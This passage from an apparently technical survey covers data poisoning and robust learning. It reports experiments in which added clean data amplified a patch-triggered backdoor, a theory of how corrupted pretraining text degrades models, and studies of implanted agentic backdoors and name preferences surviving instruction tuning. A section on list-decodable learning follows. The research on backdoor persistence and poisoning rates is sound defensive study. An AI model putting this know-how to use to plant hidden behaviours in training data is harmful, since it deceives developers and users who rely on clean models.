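Adding good data can even strengthen the effect of corrupted data, a possibility that breakdown points do not account for. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the wrong label 7, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without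 the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%. The network almost never classified test images without the patch as 7. In language models trained on data sets of a fixed size, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of bad data and nearly absent when all of the data were bad.

They explain this with a linear regression that penalises large weights. In the bad examples, the patch always occurs with the task, so the fit can attribute the wrong response to either. Suppose the input is 3 for the task and 1 for the patch. With a weak penalty on the sum of squared weights, the fit with the smallest penalty attributes nine tenths of the response to the task and one tenth to the patch. Adding good examples of the same task, with ordinary responses, forces the task's weight to zero, so the patch accounts for the whole response. When the patch appears with a new task, its effect is therefore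 ten times as large as it would be without the good examples.

The average quality of a model, by contrast, does depend on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share ε of the training text and measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text. The decline grew roughly as a power of ε, with a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time. They prove that smooth losses would give an exponent of 2, because the parameters would move in proportion to ε, as the influence function predicts, and the error near the minimum grows with the square of that movement.

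They obtain other exponents from a regression with heavy-tailed inputs, where the threshold for clipping large values depends on ε, the share of bad examples. If the probability that an input's squared length exceeds t falls like t⁻³, the excess error grows like ε^0.6 when the number of examples per parameter is fixed, and like ε^1.33 when examples are plentiful. Reducing ε tenfold then cuts the excess error about 4-fold in the first case and 22-fold in the second.

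It is less clear how long an implanted behaviour lasts. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened it. They tested only narrow behaviours and did not examine whether these survive the later training stages that turn a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that an implanted behaviour survived those stages when 0.1% of the training data was bad, while benchmark scores matched those of clean models. That share of bad data is about 30 times the share for the smallest model in the 250-document experiment and about 600 times the share for the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a general preference for one of two names, with no rare phrase to trigger it. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift in preference,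 and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

### Learning when most of the data are bad

When the good examples are in the minority, a method can still return several candidate answers, one of which is right. This is called list-decodable learning, and Charikar and colleagues credit the idea to Balcan and colleagues (2008). Only a share α of the data has to be good, and the rest may be anything. Suppose 30 of 100 measurements cluster around the true value of 5. An adversary who controls the other 70 can build two more clusters of 30, say around 50 and 500, but not a third. A method that lists the centre of every cluster of 30 returns at most three values, and one of them is close to 5. About 1/α candidates are enough in such simple cases.

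A few verified examples can then pick the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues estimate that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In the example above, a single verified measurement near 5 would be enough. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) mentions crowdsourcing as an application, since most participants may be unreliable but someone can check a small part of their work.

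The best candidate becomes less accurate as good data become scarcer. For a mean, Charikar and colleagues prove an error of about σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread of the good data and α is the fraction of the data that is good. With 1% good data, the error is about 10σ. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that the error often must grow without limit as α approaches zero. A longer list can reduce the error. For normal data with a known spread, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that one candidate can come within any chosen distance ε of the true mean if the list has about exp(C·log²(1/α)/ε²) entries, where C is a constant. Halving ε raises this length to the fourth power, so a list of 10 becomes a list of 10,000.

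In *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) extended the approach to regression. Their algorithm returns a list of about 1/α coefficient vectors, one close to the true vector, even if an adversary chose most of the examples. The good inputs must be spread out in every direction, and they prove that every method needs this condition. If most of the good inputs lay in a single plane, very different coefficients would fit them equally well. For a fixed α, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, but the exponent grows like 1/α⁸, which is 65,536 for α = 1/4, ignoring constant factors.

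These guarantees do not extend to ordinary network training. Karmalkar and colleagues study linear models, and the general theorems of Charikar and colleagues require each example's loss to be convex in the parameters, which is not true of a network's loss.
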